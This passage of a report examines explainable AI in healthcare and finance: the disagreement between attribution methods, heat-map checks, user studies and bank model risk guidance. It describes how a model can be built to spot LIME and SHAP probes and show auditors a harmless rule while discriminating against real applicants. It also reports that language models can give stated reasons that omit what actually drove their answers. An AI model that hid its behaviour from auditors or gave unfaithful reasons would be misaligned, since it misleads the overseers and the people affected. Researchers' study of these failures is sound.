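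Larger samples reduce the noise but take longer. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for one from an image-recognition network. An emergency nurse cannot wait ten minutes to find out why an alert appeared. Verma and Dickerson, drawing on their experience in finance and healthcare companies, reported in 2021 that the standard versions of SHAP and LIME were too slow for very large datasets, and that most organisations could not produce explanations quickly enough for end-users.

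Heavy computation is the fault most likely to keep an explanation out of use, because everyone can see when the software is too slow. Computers and algorithms have improved since those reports, and hospitals like those in San Diego show reasons beside live alerts. Heavy computation remains a problem for large language models, as Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees found. An institution can get explanations sooner by cutting the sample, but the explanations are then more uncertain, and users usually get no error bars to show it.

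### Methods that disagree on the same case

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used attribution methods in their work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

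Almost all of them said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable. They cared about whether the explanations listed the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose SHAP lists debt, missed payment and income as the top three inputs, while LIME lists missed payment, debt and age. The lists share two of three inputs, so their "feature agreement" is 0.67. No input is in the same position in both lists, so their "rank agreement" is zero.

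The researchers then compared six methods on several datasets, including records of 1,000 German loan applicants. Disagreement was common, and it was generally stronger for the loan data, which had 20 inputs, than for a dataset about criminal defendants, which had seven. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. This is unfortunate because complicated models with many inputs are the kind that people need help to understand.

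Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to about 25 people, roughly half from universities and half from companies, and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, people often chose KernelSHAP. Asked how they dealt with disagreement in their own work, participants in 86 per cent of responses either described an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

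Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The invented applicant's two Shapley explanations conflict, yet each is correct for its own comparison. But if specialists cannot decide between explanations, a loan officer is unlikely to do better. In practice, the loan officer will probably see only one explanation, because the developer has already picked a method. This avoids confusion but hides that another reasonable method would have given different reasons.

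*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This could make explanations less confusing, but methods can agree without being faithful to the model. Two methods might agree because they share a flaw, and developers would then have lost disagreement as a useful warning sign.

### Heat maps

There are two common ways to make a heat map. One is to hide patches of the image in turn and record how much the output changes. LIME uses a version of this method that greys out random combinations of patches. The other is to use the network's gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. Some gradient methods use a layer deep inside the network instead of individual pixels, which produces the blurry patches often seen on medical scans. *Explainability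 and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes all such maps as approximations of which regions influence a prediction.

Researchers can check whether a heat map depends on what the network has learned by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. The new map should look completely different, because the randomised network retains nothing from its training on chest X-rays. Some methods fail this test because their maps hardly change. They mostly highlight edges and other strong shapes in the image itself. On an X-ray, these include the outline of a lung or a tumour, so the map can look medically sensible without reflecting anything the network learned. A radiologist who judges heat maps by whether they look plausible could easily approve it.

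Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement. Krishna and colleagues found that two well-known gradient methods ranked the pixels of the same images in almost unrelated orders, with a correlation of 0.001. The correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was much higher, about 0.90, when both used larger patches. The size of the regions therefore affects how consistent the maps appear.

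Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only which part of an image mattered, not what the model responded to there. Suppose a network predicts pneumonia, and the map marks the lower part of the left lung. The network may have responded to the cloudy area that a radiologist would look for, or to a tube, a scar or the texture that a particular scanner produces. The map would mark the same region in each case. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies photographs as "retro" because of their brown tint. No set of highlighted patches can show that the tint was the reason.

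A hospital can install heat-map software without solving this problem, because the software still produces a neat picture. The radiologist has to guess what the network detected in the highlighted area, and will tend to assume it was the medical sign a radiologist would have looked for.

### Explanations designed to mislead

The failures described so far can happen when everyone is honest, but a dishonest developer can also build a model that discriminates while giving harmless-looking explanations. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated this way. One method exploits the altered copies that both tools create, many of which do not look like real people. The developer trains a detector to tell real applicants from altered copies. The system then applies a discriminatory rule, such as refusing women, to real applicants, and an innocent rule based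 on, say, income to the copies. LIME and SHAP mostly test the system with altered copies, so their explanations show income as the main reason.

The developer may have a simpler option, because most applicants have several valid counterfactuals and a lender can choose which to show. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman she would have been approved with a higher income, more years in her job and a smaller loan. This explanation is true, but it omits a much shorter counterfactual, that the model would have approved her if she were a man.

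The demonstrations prove that manipulation is possible, but they are not evidence that banks do it. Discrimination can also stay hidden without bad intent. Cickovic and Serafino mention the Apple Card, whose users complained in 2019 that women received lower credit limits than men with similar finances. The model did not use gender as an input, so an attribution could not have listed it, even if other inputs had acted as substitutes for gender.

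Neither an adviser nor an applicant can detect this kind of problem from one explanation, so it makes little sense to leave the judgement to them. Someone with access to the model and many real decisions has to compare how it treats different groups.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its own answer in ordinary sentences, or it can turn another model's attributions into prose. Both kinds of explanation are much easier to read than a bar chart. Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, argue that a psychiatrist with a 15-minute appointment has no use for a SHAP plot, which is "just more data to interpret". They propose having a language model write a short summary for the clinician, based on the attributions, clinical guidelines and the patient's history. They cite a similar existing system for suicide risk, in which a conventional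 model predicts the risk from clinical notes, SHAP picks out the main risk and protective factors, and a language model writes them up in the format of a standard assessment.

This would remove some of the interpretation work but add another step where an explanation can go wrong. If SHAP gives misleading attributions because two inputs are correlated, a language model will turn them into a clear but misleading paragraph. It may also add a cause missing from the attributions. For the invented loan applicant, it might write that the missed payment "shows difficulty managing money", although the figure of 0.25 means only that the payment raised the score relative to one reference group. Kandala and colleagues acknowledge that language models can invent things and give unfaithful explanations. Their paper is a proposal, so it does not establish how often this would happen in a clinic.

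Such summaries are fairly simple to check in principle. Researchers can compare every statement in the summary with the attributions it came from, and they can swap two of the attributions to see whether the summary changes to match. If it still gives the original reasons, the language model is writing what usually sounds right for such a patient instead of using the attributions. These checks test only the last step, so they can't show whether the attributions themselves are faithful to the model being explained.

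The reasons a language model gives for its own answers are harder to check, because there is no list of attributions to compare them with. Researchers can instead change something in the question and see whether the stated reasons reflect the change. For example, they could give a model a patient's symptoms with and without a remark that a senior doctor suspects pneumonia. If the remark changes the diagnosis to pneumonia but the explanation mentions only the cough and fever, the explanation omits what changed the diagnosis. Language models can fail tests like this because their explanations are also generated text, which can be medically convincing without describing how the model reached its answer.

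Kandala and colleagues overstate the case when they say that step-by-step reasoning makes a model's logical path "transparent by design". The steps might match the model's computation, but this needs testing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a language model generates words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. They also report that in 2024 Singapore's financial regulator found a general lack of established methods for explaining such models' outputs.

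Poor faithfulness may limit the use of these explanations less than it should, because fluent text makes a product look finished. A nurse can see that a bar chart is technical and might ask someone about it, but has less reason to suspect that a paragraph needs checking when it reads like a colleague's note. The nurse is still just as responsible for deciding whether to believe it.

### Why engineers still find attributions useful

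Many defenders of these methods accept most of the criticisms above, but reply that an explanation can help people find errors without being completely faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a model to tell whether messages from an online discussion group were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right 94 per cent of the time on messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The model would have done much worse on messages from anywhere else, but its test accuracy did not reflect this.

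The same could happen in a hospital. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome. Any engineer who sees an ID number at the top of an attribution will know that something is wrong, whether its true share is 0.30 or 0.20. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model.

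This is a strong defence of using attributions in development, because engineers can check the results. They can remove the suspicious input, retrain the model and see whether it still works. They can also rerun the explanation with a larger sample, try a different reference group or look at hundreds of cases instead of one. They might lose an afternoon to a misleading attribution. But data scientists do not always understand the charts they trust, and an attribution that leaves out a problem may give them false confidence.

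It is a much weaker justification for showing the same attributions to end-users. A loan officer cannot retrain the model to find out whether the missed payment mattered, and a nurse cannot look at several hundred similar patients before answering an alert. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from international insurance supervisors that firms should consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools are inadequate. If an institution keeps the complex model, its staff have to decide how much weight to give an explanation they cannot test.

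## Why explanations built by developers do not fit their users

An engineer can test a doubtful attribution, but a nurse or loan officer needs someone to turn it into an explanation they can use. In most projects, developers do this because few teams have a specialist in designing explanations. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested how well developers do this job and whether written rules help.

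### An experiment with 194 developers

The participants were graduate students on a course about building machine-learning software. Nearly two-thirds had done data science in an internship, research post or job, and 29 per cent had worked in industry. The course had given them 160 minutes of lectures on explainability, two readings and a lab session, mostly about techniques such as LIME.

Each participant spent about eight hours explaining an imaginary low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The device uses a picture of the eye and the patient's age and gender to grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The researchers supplied the images and a trained neural network. Participants had to produce a general explanation of the device, such as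 a handbook, and an explanation of one patient's result, such as a printed handout.

Every participant also received a policy to follow. The short version was one sentence from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a White House document, calling for plain-language documentation, notice of who was responsible for the system, and clear explanations of outcomes. The long version added requirements such as describing the device's limitations, naming the personal data it used, telling people how to report harm, and writing for untrained readers at a 13-year-old's reading level. Some participants read that the policy was meant to help people work with AI, some read that it was meant to preserve people's dignity, and the rest were not told its purpose.

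These variations made six groups, and the 124 participants assessed their own compliance. In a second experiment, 70 students from another semester all received the long policy, and their grades depended on following it. The researchers also told them to write the handbook for nurses and volunteers and the handout for patients.

The wording of the policy barely mattered in the first experiment. Participants rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although even the short policy asked for this. Many reported the model's accuracy whether or not their policy required it. They often claimed to have complied when they clearly had not. Grading improved compliance with most requirements, but only 20 per cent of the second group said which personal data the device used, and 47 per cent explained how to report harm. Some of the improvement may have come from telling the second group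 who their readers were.

Almost everyone failed the reading-level requirement, and only four patient handouts passed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the study used a standard formula that counts only the length of words and sentences. By that formula, "You have diabetic retinopathy" requires a postgraduate education to read. Still, some participants did not think clear writing was their job. One argued, "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation".

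### How the explanations failed

Nahar and colleagues judged 88 per cent of the solutions to be likely incomprehensible to people without machine-learning expertise, but they did not show the explanations to nurses or patients. Beforehand, they had interviewed regulators, medical professionals and people with diabetes, and had spent two years visiting conferences where companies sold similar devices. They acknowledge that their backgrounds may have made them harsher than the average user. Two raters agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 40 explanations, so the team applied its standard consistently, but patients might judge the explanations differently.

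The researchers identified four kinds of failure:

- **Needing machine-learning expertise.** Almost half of the patient explanations highlighted parts of the eye without saying what those parts meant. Many explanations used terms such as "confusion matrix", a table of a model's right and wrong answers, where a nurse would expect medical terms such as sensitivity.
- **Ignoring how people would use the device.** About two-thirds of solutions had this problem. For example, some handbooks listed the model's accuracy for different groups of patients but did not tell nurses to take extra care with the groups for which it did badly.
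- **Needing medical expertise.** In 22 per cent of the patient explanations, participants used words such as "neovascularization" without saying that it means the growth of new blood vessels.
- **Making no sense even to experts.** This affected 7 per cent of patient explanations and 12 per cent of handbooks. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another attributed the result to "image_embedding_973", one of the network's internal values.

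The only problem that grading clearly reduced was the failure to consider how people would use the device, and it did so mainly in the handbooks. In the graded group, 24 per cent of handbooks still had this problem, compared with 79 per cent of patient handouts. The policy required a section on limitations and harms, which participants could not write without thinking a little about how the device would be used in the clinic. Rules can evidently make developers add missing content, but these rules did not help them notice when a reader would be confused.

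A few participants did well. One handout told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described it in plain words and advised seeing an eye specialist urgently. The clinicians whom the researchers had consulted preferred just the result, the next step and a contact for questions, and even the better handouts contained more than that. None of those three items requires SHAP or a heat map. Yet 98 per cent of the patient explanations in the first experiment marked regions of the eye image, no doubt partly because the course had taught participants to do so.

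A medical device company would probably employ people who know more about healthcare than these students did, and might hire a designer. The experiment is therefore good evidence about developers working without such help, but weaker evidence about the best commercial products.

### What intensive-care staff wanted instead

Developers can misjudge what clinicians need even when they work closely together. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) followed the design of a prediction tool at a Zurich intensive care unit for about a year. The tool predicted whether patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst blood vessel would develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a dangerous loss of blood supply to the brain, in the next 48 hours.

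The study reports 112 participants by adding 95 survey responses, six people in a focus group and 11 interviews, so it may count some people twice. Only four were developers. The survey took place before clinicians had seen the tool, and the differences described below come from the interviews.

The developers wanted clinicians to understand the model, so they added a chart of Shapley values that showed how each blood test had affected the predicted risk over time. One senior doctor had no use for it, saying "I am not a mathematician". The doctor wanted to look at a day when the score was high and see whether the team had ordered a scan, whether the patient had developed ischaemia, and whether the score fell after a drug to reduce pressure in the brain. The developers were aiming for interpretability, while clinicians looked for clinical plausibility, meaning a result that made sense for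 the patient in front of them.

The two groups also trusted different sources. Developers relied on the data, because the model had selected the factors that predicted best. Clinicians combined the model's output with what they saw at the bedside. For example, a patient who can no longer move an arm may be in serious trouble, but the model's data did not include that symptom. One doctor suggested letting staff enter such findings to see how they combined with the other data.

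Their third disagreement was about new knowledge. Developers hoped the model would find new patterns, but clinicians trusted patterns that medical research had already established. One doctor accepted that the severity of the bleeding raised the risk, but suspected that the link with white blood cells was a coincidence. The suspicion was reasonable, because the developers had only 143 patients' records and began with 60 possible factors. Another doctor pointed out that if the model were right about an unfamiliar blood marker, the unit could learn a lot from it.

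That last comment shows the risk of judging a model by plausibility. Clinicians who trust a model only when its output matches their own judgment will ignore it when it detects something they missed. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a sepsis system that had to delay its alerts until patients showed symptoms, because clinicians did not trust earlier ones. Giving clinicians exactly the explanations they ask for could therefore make a tool more popular but less valuable.

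One unit and four developers cannot represent all of medicine, but other work reaches a similar conclusion. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) argues that algorithmic explanations often help experts but not end-users. It recommends telling doctors and patients where the data came from, how well the model performs, how uncertain it is and whether it may be biased, information that mostly belongs in documentation.

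### What finance staff wanted

*Identifying XAI User Needs* (Kim, Maathuis and colleagues, 2024) examined two systems that financial companies were already using. One, used by a business lender, shows underwriters the chance of approving a loan and the three factors that most affected it. The other gives insurance claims a fraud score and shows the top five factors. The researchers interviewed five people about each system.

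Interviewees at both companies wanted explanations to point to a next step. An engineer on the fraud system said it was clear why the model had flagged a claim, but investigators still asked what they were supposed to do about it. Both groups also said staff had to add context from outside the model. A former underwriter described the output as a good starting point that needed qualitative information about the business.

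Only the interviewees from the fraud company asked for a coherent narrative. Suppose a system flags a new policy, a claim made a week later and a repair bill from a distant garage. An investigator needs to know whether these fit together as a staged accident, but a list of factors leaves the investigator to work that out. The lender's staff did not ask for a narrative, probably because they already assess loans by checking factors one by one. A list of factors can therefore suit one job in finance but not another.

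Kim and colleagues also reviewed 73 studies that tested explanations on users. Only one assessed whether explanations were actionable, and none looked at narratives. Researchers could thoroughly test qualities such as trust and satisfaction without discovering that investigators did not know what to do next.

For *Audience-Dependent Explanations for AI-Based Risk Management Tools* (2021), Hadji Misheva, Jaggi and colleagues interviewed 11 people from seven Swiss financial organisations. The interviewees agreed that developers, managers and affected people need different explanations, and said that executives mainly want to know whether a model follows financial logic. Like Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees, they also reported that LIME and SHAP mostly served developers.

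Neither study gives much direct evidence from end-users. The Swiss interviewees were engineers, managers, and legal and risk experts, and those who discussed the fraud system were developers and consultants speaking on behalf of claims staff. Their accounts are plausible, particularly because the Zurich doctors also wanted context, but developers can misjudge what users want from an explanation as well as how to write one.

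### Preferred explanations and useful explanations

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart-care professionals about a prototype that predicts when a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. They showed each participant the same case with a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and a short rule produced by a method called Anchors. Twelve participants ranked SHAP first. They liked its colours and quick overview, and many said it matched their clinical experience. Ten thought the rule, which used only two blood values, was too simple.

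Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, had ten Italian clinicians compare SHAP with a decision tree and a Bayesian network, a diagram of how factors depend on one another. The model being explained predicted whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital admission. SHAP was the favourite again, although emergency doctors were more divided than infectious-disease specialists. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors use in their heads.

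These results seem to contradict those from Zurich, but the doctor there who rejected the chart of changing blood tests had no complaint about a simpler bar chart of Shapley values for facts known at admission. Whether clinicians like SHAP may depend on whether it shows a few familiar factors in a familiar format or many unfamiliar ones changing over time.

Preference is a poor guide to usefulness, though. Nine of the German interviewees said they could learn something about the prediction's accuracy from the SHAP chart. A SHAP chart does not show how often the model is right, so they could only have judged whether the model's reasons looked sensible. Six people at first misread the counterfactuals as measurements taken at different times, which in practice could lead someone to think a patient's blood results had changed. Others worried that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin might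 prompt an unnecessary blood transfusion.

In the Italian study, Bergomi and colleagues deliberately chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, yet clinicians agreed with 86 per cent of all predictions on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72 per cent of the wrong ones. The study had no comparison group without explanations, and the wrong cases were probably harder, so we cannot attribute this to SHAP. But clinicians can find an explanation easy to understand and still fail to notice that the model is mistaken.

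What people say they want also depends on how researchers ask. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes surveys in which dermatology patients gave explainability more weight than accuracy. When members of the public in a British study had to choose between the two for healthcare, 86 to 92 per cent chose accuracy.

### Why developers build what they can compute

Nahar and colleagues found some evidence that developers lack empathy for users. Developers also find it much easier to produce and score a technical explanation than to test one on a user. In the Italian study, the researchers checked how often each explanation matched the model's prediction. SHAP matched in all 50 cases and the decision tree in 48. A program can run this check in moments without involving a clinician. SHAP's perfect score was guaranteed, because its values always add up to the model's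 output. To find out what clinicians thought, the team had to record a training video, recruit ten specialists and have them work through ten cases each.

Hekler and Buettner argue that academic pressure to publish favours papers in which AI beats doctors, or scores well on a standard dataset, over slow projects with clinicians. This is their opinion rather than a measured effect, but it is consistent with how few explainability studies involve users.

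Developers may also have little contact with the people they build for. Technical staff told Hadji Misheva and colleagues that modelling teams in finance are usually small and work separately from daily operations. In healthcare, Haas and colleagues point out that developers generally need regulatory approval for a medical device before they can test it in live care, but must first show that the device is transparent to get that approval. Until they have approval, they are mostly limited to testing prototypes, as Haas and colleagues did.

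Even developers who know what users want may be unable to provide it. AI experts interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) said they could not work out a model's limitations and safeguards without clinicians' help. The Zurich team knew that doctors wanted to see the patient's scans and treatments beside the risk score, but the hospital's records system was closed to outside software. Doctors had to look up the scans and treatments separately, which a better attribution method would not have changed.

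Some developers do adapt explanations to their readers. *On Two XAI Cultures* (2021) describes a US consumer lender whose machine-learning team had to explain a credit model to compliance and legal staff. The staff could understand a list of important inputs, but would have needed a lot of teaching to read SHAP plots. The team gave them simplified explanations, approval rates for different groups of applicants, and individual cases to examine, including some in which human reviewers had overturned a decision. When the staff objected to something, the team changed the model and explained it again. One of the paper's authors was an intern at the lender, so this is an insider's account of a success. The staff could also send the model back, which gave its developers a strong reason to find out what they needed. Developers have less reason to do this for nurses and loan officers, who usually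 have to work with whatever model their employer has chosen.

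## How banks approve models they cannot fully explain

A bad credit model can lose a bank money on thousands of loans before anyone notices. Banks therefore ask people who did not build the model to check it before the bank relies on it. This is called model risk management. US regulators describe how it should work in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2 and issued on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve wrote it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

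Suppose a large US bank scores personal loans with a simple scorecard and wants to replace it with a model made of several hundred decision trees. The new model predicts defaults better in early tests, and the bank may approve it even though nobody can read it directly.

### From development to the first loan

The developers first state what the model is for, then train it and test it on loans it has not seen, including loans from a later period. They are also the first to read its explanations, which may lead them to drop an unsuitable input, such as the branch where a customer applied. The regulators encourage developers to consult the people who will use the model, but the guidance does not require it. A loan officer could point out at this stage that some of the model's reasons would make no sense to customers.

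Developers can also give up on a complex model. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives an example in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business, but the model did not consistently beat the existing one, and its training data did not represent the data it would be used on. The bank postponed the new model, partly because its complexity made it harder to assess. It is unclear what the bank would have done with a model that was just as opaque but clearly better.

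If the loan model passes testing, the developers document its data, assumptions and limits, and the bank adds it to an inventory of its models. Validators and auditors are the main readers of this documentation. A validator will probably send it back if it does not explain why the model uses a certain input. Regulators give examples of what documentation is for, such as keeping operations running, tracking recommendations and fixing faulty models, but their examples do not include helping a loan officer understand a score.

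The model then goes to validation, where independent experts look for weaknesses. The regulators call this "effective challenge", and expect these experts to have enough knowledge to criticise a model and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They also check that the model's design makes sense. With the old scorecard, a validator could read the points and confirm that a missed payment lowers the score, but nobody can do this with several hundred trees. The regulators suggest that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. This is the guidance's only mention of interpretability, and it presents benchmarking as an alternative, so a validator could compare the new model's predictions with the scorecard's instead of studying SHAP values.

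Validators also compare predictions with what happened. If the model predicts a 5 per cent risk of default for a group of borrowers and about 5 per cent of them default, this supports using the model even if nobody knows how it arrived at the figure.

Validators who do use SHAP can test its explanations much as developers can. The FSB advises institutions not to rely too much on one explanation method and to combine two or more where appropriate. But Krishna and colleagues found that methods often disagree, so a second method may give the validator a different explanation without showing which one is right.

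The managers who approve the model probably read the validators' conclusions rather than the SHAP charts. They can still approve a model that is poorly explained. The FSB lists "compensating controls" for models with limited explainability, including stricter limits on their use, stress tests, comparison with a rival model and closer human review of outputs. For the loan model, managers might cap the size of the loans it can approve or send borderline applications to a loan officer. If such controls cannot reduce the risk to a level the bank accepts, the FSB recommends considering a more explainable model, even one that performs worse. SR 26-2 also allows for banks with an urgent business need to start using a model before validation is complete, with extra controls and a warning to the relevant people about its limitations.

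After launch, the bank keeps checking that the model performs as expected. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur report in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025) that a project manager at one bank checked prediction error every quarter to find problems such as a dip in the incoming data. Explanations can help find the cause. For instance, if income suddenly stops affecting scores, the income data may no longer be reaching the model. But checking prediction error would not reveal that the explanations shown to loan officers were wrong.

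All of this is harder if the bank buys the model. The vendor may keep the code, training data and method secret, but regulators still expect the bank to understand the model's design and check its performance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that third-party models make it harder for institutions to meet existing requirements. A validator who can only submit applications and see the scores can still test the predictions, but is less likely to find out why they are wrong.

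### What SR 26-2 changed

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued in April 2011 and the FDIC had adopted in 2017. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement about models for detecting money laundering. The OCC dropped its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models too, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin announcing the change.

The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they use unusually many models or unusually complex ones. It covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, including the loan model. It excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". These systems' answers are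 also the hardest to explain with the usual methods. If the bank had a language model read applicants' bank statements and recommend a decision, the bank would have to work out suitable controls from its own risk management practices.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", so an examiner should not criticise the bank merely because its validators ignored interpretability. However, the regulators add in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The bank must also still by law tell refused applicants the principal reasons, so it needs some explanations for this model.

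In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by the end of November 2026. The FDIC did publish a separate request, but it concerned examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, according to unnamed sources in a June Reuters report published by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

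The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), it sorts uses of AI into four risk tiers, with real-time credit decisions in the highest and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The tier depends partly on whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as adverse action notices. A rationale could pass this test and still leave a loan officer unsure whether to trust the score.

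Examiners may also consider whether staff who oversee important uses of AI have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). To check this, an examiner could ask to see what appears on a loan officer's screen. But examiners do not have to use the framework, and it is too new to know whether they will ask.

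Like the United States, many countries say little about explanations. In their September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that only a few national authorities had issued specific guidance on model risk, mostly for models used for regulatory purposes. Many of these guidelines do not mention explainability but imply it through other requirements, such as documentation and independent review, because a reviewer cannot assess a model that nobody understands. Such requirements would be hard to meet with complex AI models. When the requirement for explainability is only implied, each bank has to judge how much explanation is enough and convince its validators and supervisors.

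### What finance professionals put first

Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 people between April and November 2025 about how explanations compete with a bank's other priorities. Ten worked at commercial banks, five at AI vendors, and the rest at development banks, consultancies and an electronic money company. Most were managers, developers or analysts. The study's abstract mentions regulators, but the participant list includes only two "internal regulators", one at a vendor and one at the electronic money company. No participant is listed as a loan officer or customer adviser.

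The researchers asked participants to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain their order. Participants generally ranked accuracy and compliance above ease of understanding, and some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. It is unclear which of the two ranked higher overall, because the researchers used the rankings to start a conversation and did not publish counts. They describe accuracy and compliance as prerequisites, and ease of understanding as the "gateway to adoption", meaning that staff will not use a system they cannot understand.

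Compliance and explainability also overlap. A participant who certifies AI systems said that without explainability, "you would just not get the approval". Another said explainability was "for the regulator mostly". These participants cared about explanations, but they counted explaining a model to a regulator as part of compliance. They gave a lower rank to making the model easy for staff to understand.

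Two participants at one bank said European authorities do not allow black-box models such as neural networks in decision-making. This is probably too sweeping, since the FSB reports that neural networks are among the models banks use for credit scoring. But banks can avoid complex models even without a ban. Evite and colleagues cite a finding by Kuiper and colleagues that organisations worry that such models might trigger long approval processes. A participant who worked in a market with lighter regulation said supervisors there did not really ask how the model worked.

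The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The researchers recruited participants through their own network, social media and referrals, and most came from European institutions, where data protection and AI laws may make people more concerned about compliance. The study is reasonable evidence of how people who build, sell and manage these systems think about explanations, but it cannot show how common these views are.

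### What front-line staff receive

Before the bank launches the loan model, its validators may learn a lot that would help a loan officer. They may find that the model does badly for self-employed applicants, or that two of its inputs are so closely related that their separate attributions mean little. SR 26-2 notes that users benefit from understanding a model's limitations and from adding other information to its output, but it does not describe how findings in the validation report should reach the loan officer.

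The participant who certifies AI systems told Evite and colleagues that explanations get simpler closer to the final user. The user might see only "no, because your balance is too low", while a developer or auditor tracing the decision gets more technical detail. A short message makes sense, but the loan officer also needs to know when to doubt it.

Translating a technical explanation for colleagues takes work that the approval process may not allow for. One developer showed SHAP plots to a business team used to regression coefficients, the fixed weights in a simpler statistical model. The team could not understand the plots, so the developer manually sorted the model's inputs into those that steadily raised the score, those that lowered it and those with a more complicated effect. Another participant's company used language models to make Shapley values easier to read. A third participant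 warned that such explanations need constant manual checking.

Compensating controls can make loan officers' job even harder. When a bank cannot explain a model well, the FSB suggests more human oversight as one remedy. The bank might then have loan officers review more of the model's decisions, with only poor explanations to help them judge each one. If they approve whatever the model recommends, their review gives the bank little protection against mistakes.

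To guard against this danger, the FSB recommends that overseers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and that banks track when staff override a model and reward the quality of their decisions. Time pressure makes this oversight harder. A participant from the electronic money company said that financial crime investigators had targets to clear cases within one to three days. Such short deadlines give investigators a good reason to accept a plausible explanation without looking into it.

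### Should banks accept opaque models that perform better?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that regulators may need to accept limited explainability in return for better performance, if banks have adequate safeguards. Better models could help banks control their risks and serve customers better. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, the paper suggests tighter limits, such as allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk or setting a minimum level of capital however low the model's estimate of loan risk. It also urges regulators to train their staff to evaluate AI models.

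The FSB, whose guidance is not binding, accepts that better predictions may justify a less explainable model in some kinds of fraud detection, but thinks credit and insurance decisions may need more explainability because they can greatly affect customers. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. The main changes concerned AI agents. For example, firms should now set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the final version still advises firms to choose more explainable systems where appropriate and feasible, or to consider compensating controls.

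There is a good case for treating fraud differently, for example when the same bank uses a neural network to flag suspicious card payments. Customers usually report fraud within weeks, and the bank can ask them whether a blocked payment was genuine, so it quickly learns about both missed fraud and wrongly blocked payments. Criminals also change their methods, which makes it risky to wait for a model that everyone understands. A wrongly blocked payment can be distressing, but the bank can often put it right with a phone call.

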